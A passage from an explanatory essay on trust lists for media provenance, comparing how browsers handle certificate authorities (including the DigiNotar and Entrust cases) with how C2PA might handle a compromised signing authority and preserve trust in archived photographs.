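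Several competing lists would be a partial safeguard. Mozilla, Microsoft, Apple and Google each decide which authorities their own software trusts, so each can remove one without waiting for the others. A single strict company can discipline an authority, because few websites can tolerate being unreachable in a major browser. C2PA has one official list, and if C2PA were slow to act, nobody else would be as well placed to make it act.

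Competing lists for media would put less pressure on authorities, though. When a browser rejects a certificate, visitors see a full-page warning and the site's owner loses business. When a checker does not recognise a signature, the picture usually still appears, perhaps without a small icon, so the authority's customers might not notice for months. Different apps could also give viewers different answers about the same picture, and a politician who wanted to dismiss it would cite the app that did not recognise it. Competing lists would work best for newsrooms, whose staff can run a picture through several checkers and ask why the answers differ.

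Quickly removing a certificate authority works on the web partly because a certificate only has to be valid when a browser connects. After DigiNotar's removal, an honest website could buy a new certificate and be back the same week. A photograph of a past event, however, cannot be retaken under a new certificate. If C2PA dropped an authority after a break-in, checkers that followed its list strictly would stop recognising every genuine picture signed under that authority, including footage a court might need years later.

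Dated logs can help with this. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another large authority, but would keep accepting those logged before a cut-off in November. A provenance checker could similarly keep accepting pictures with an independent time-stamp from before the break-in. This would keep most of the archive trusted if investigators could tell when the break-in began, as they could for DigiNotar. It would not help with pictures that lack a time-stamp, or help people whose phones kept signing with a certificate that checkers had stopped accepting.
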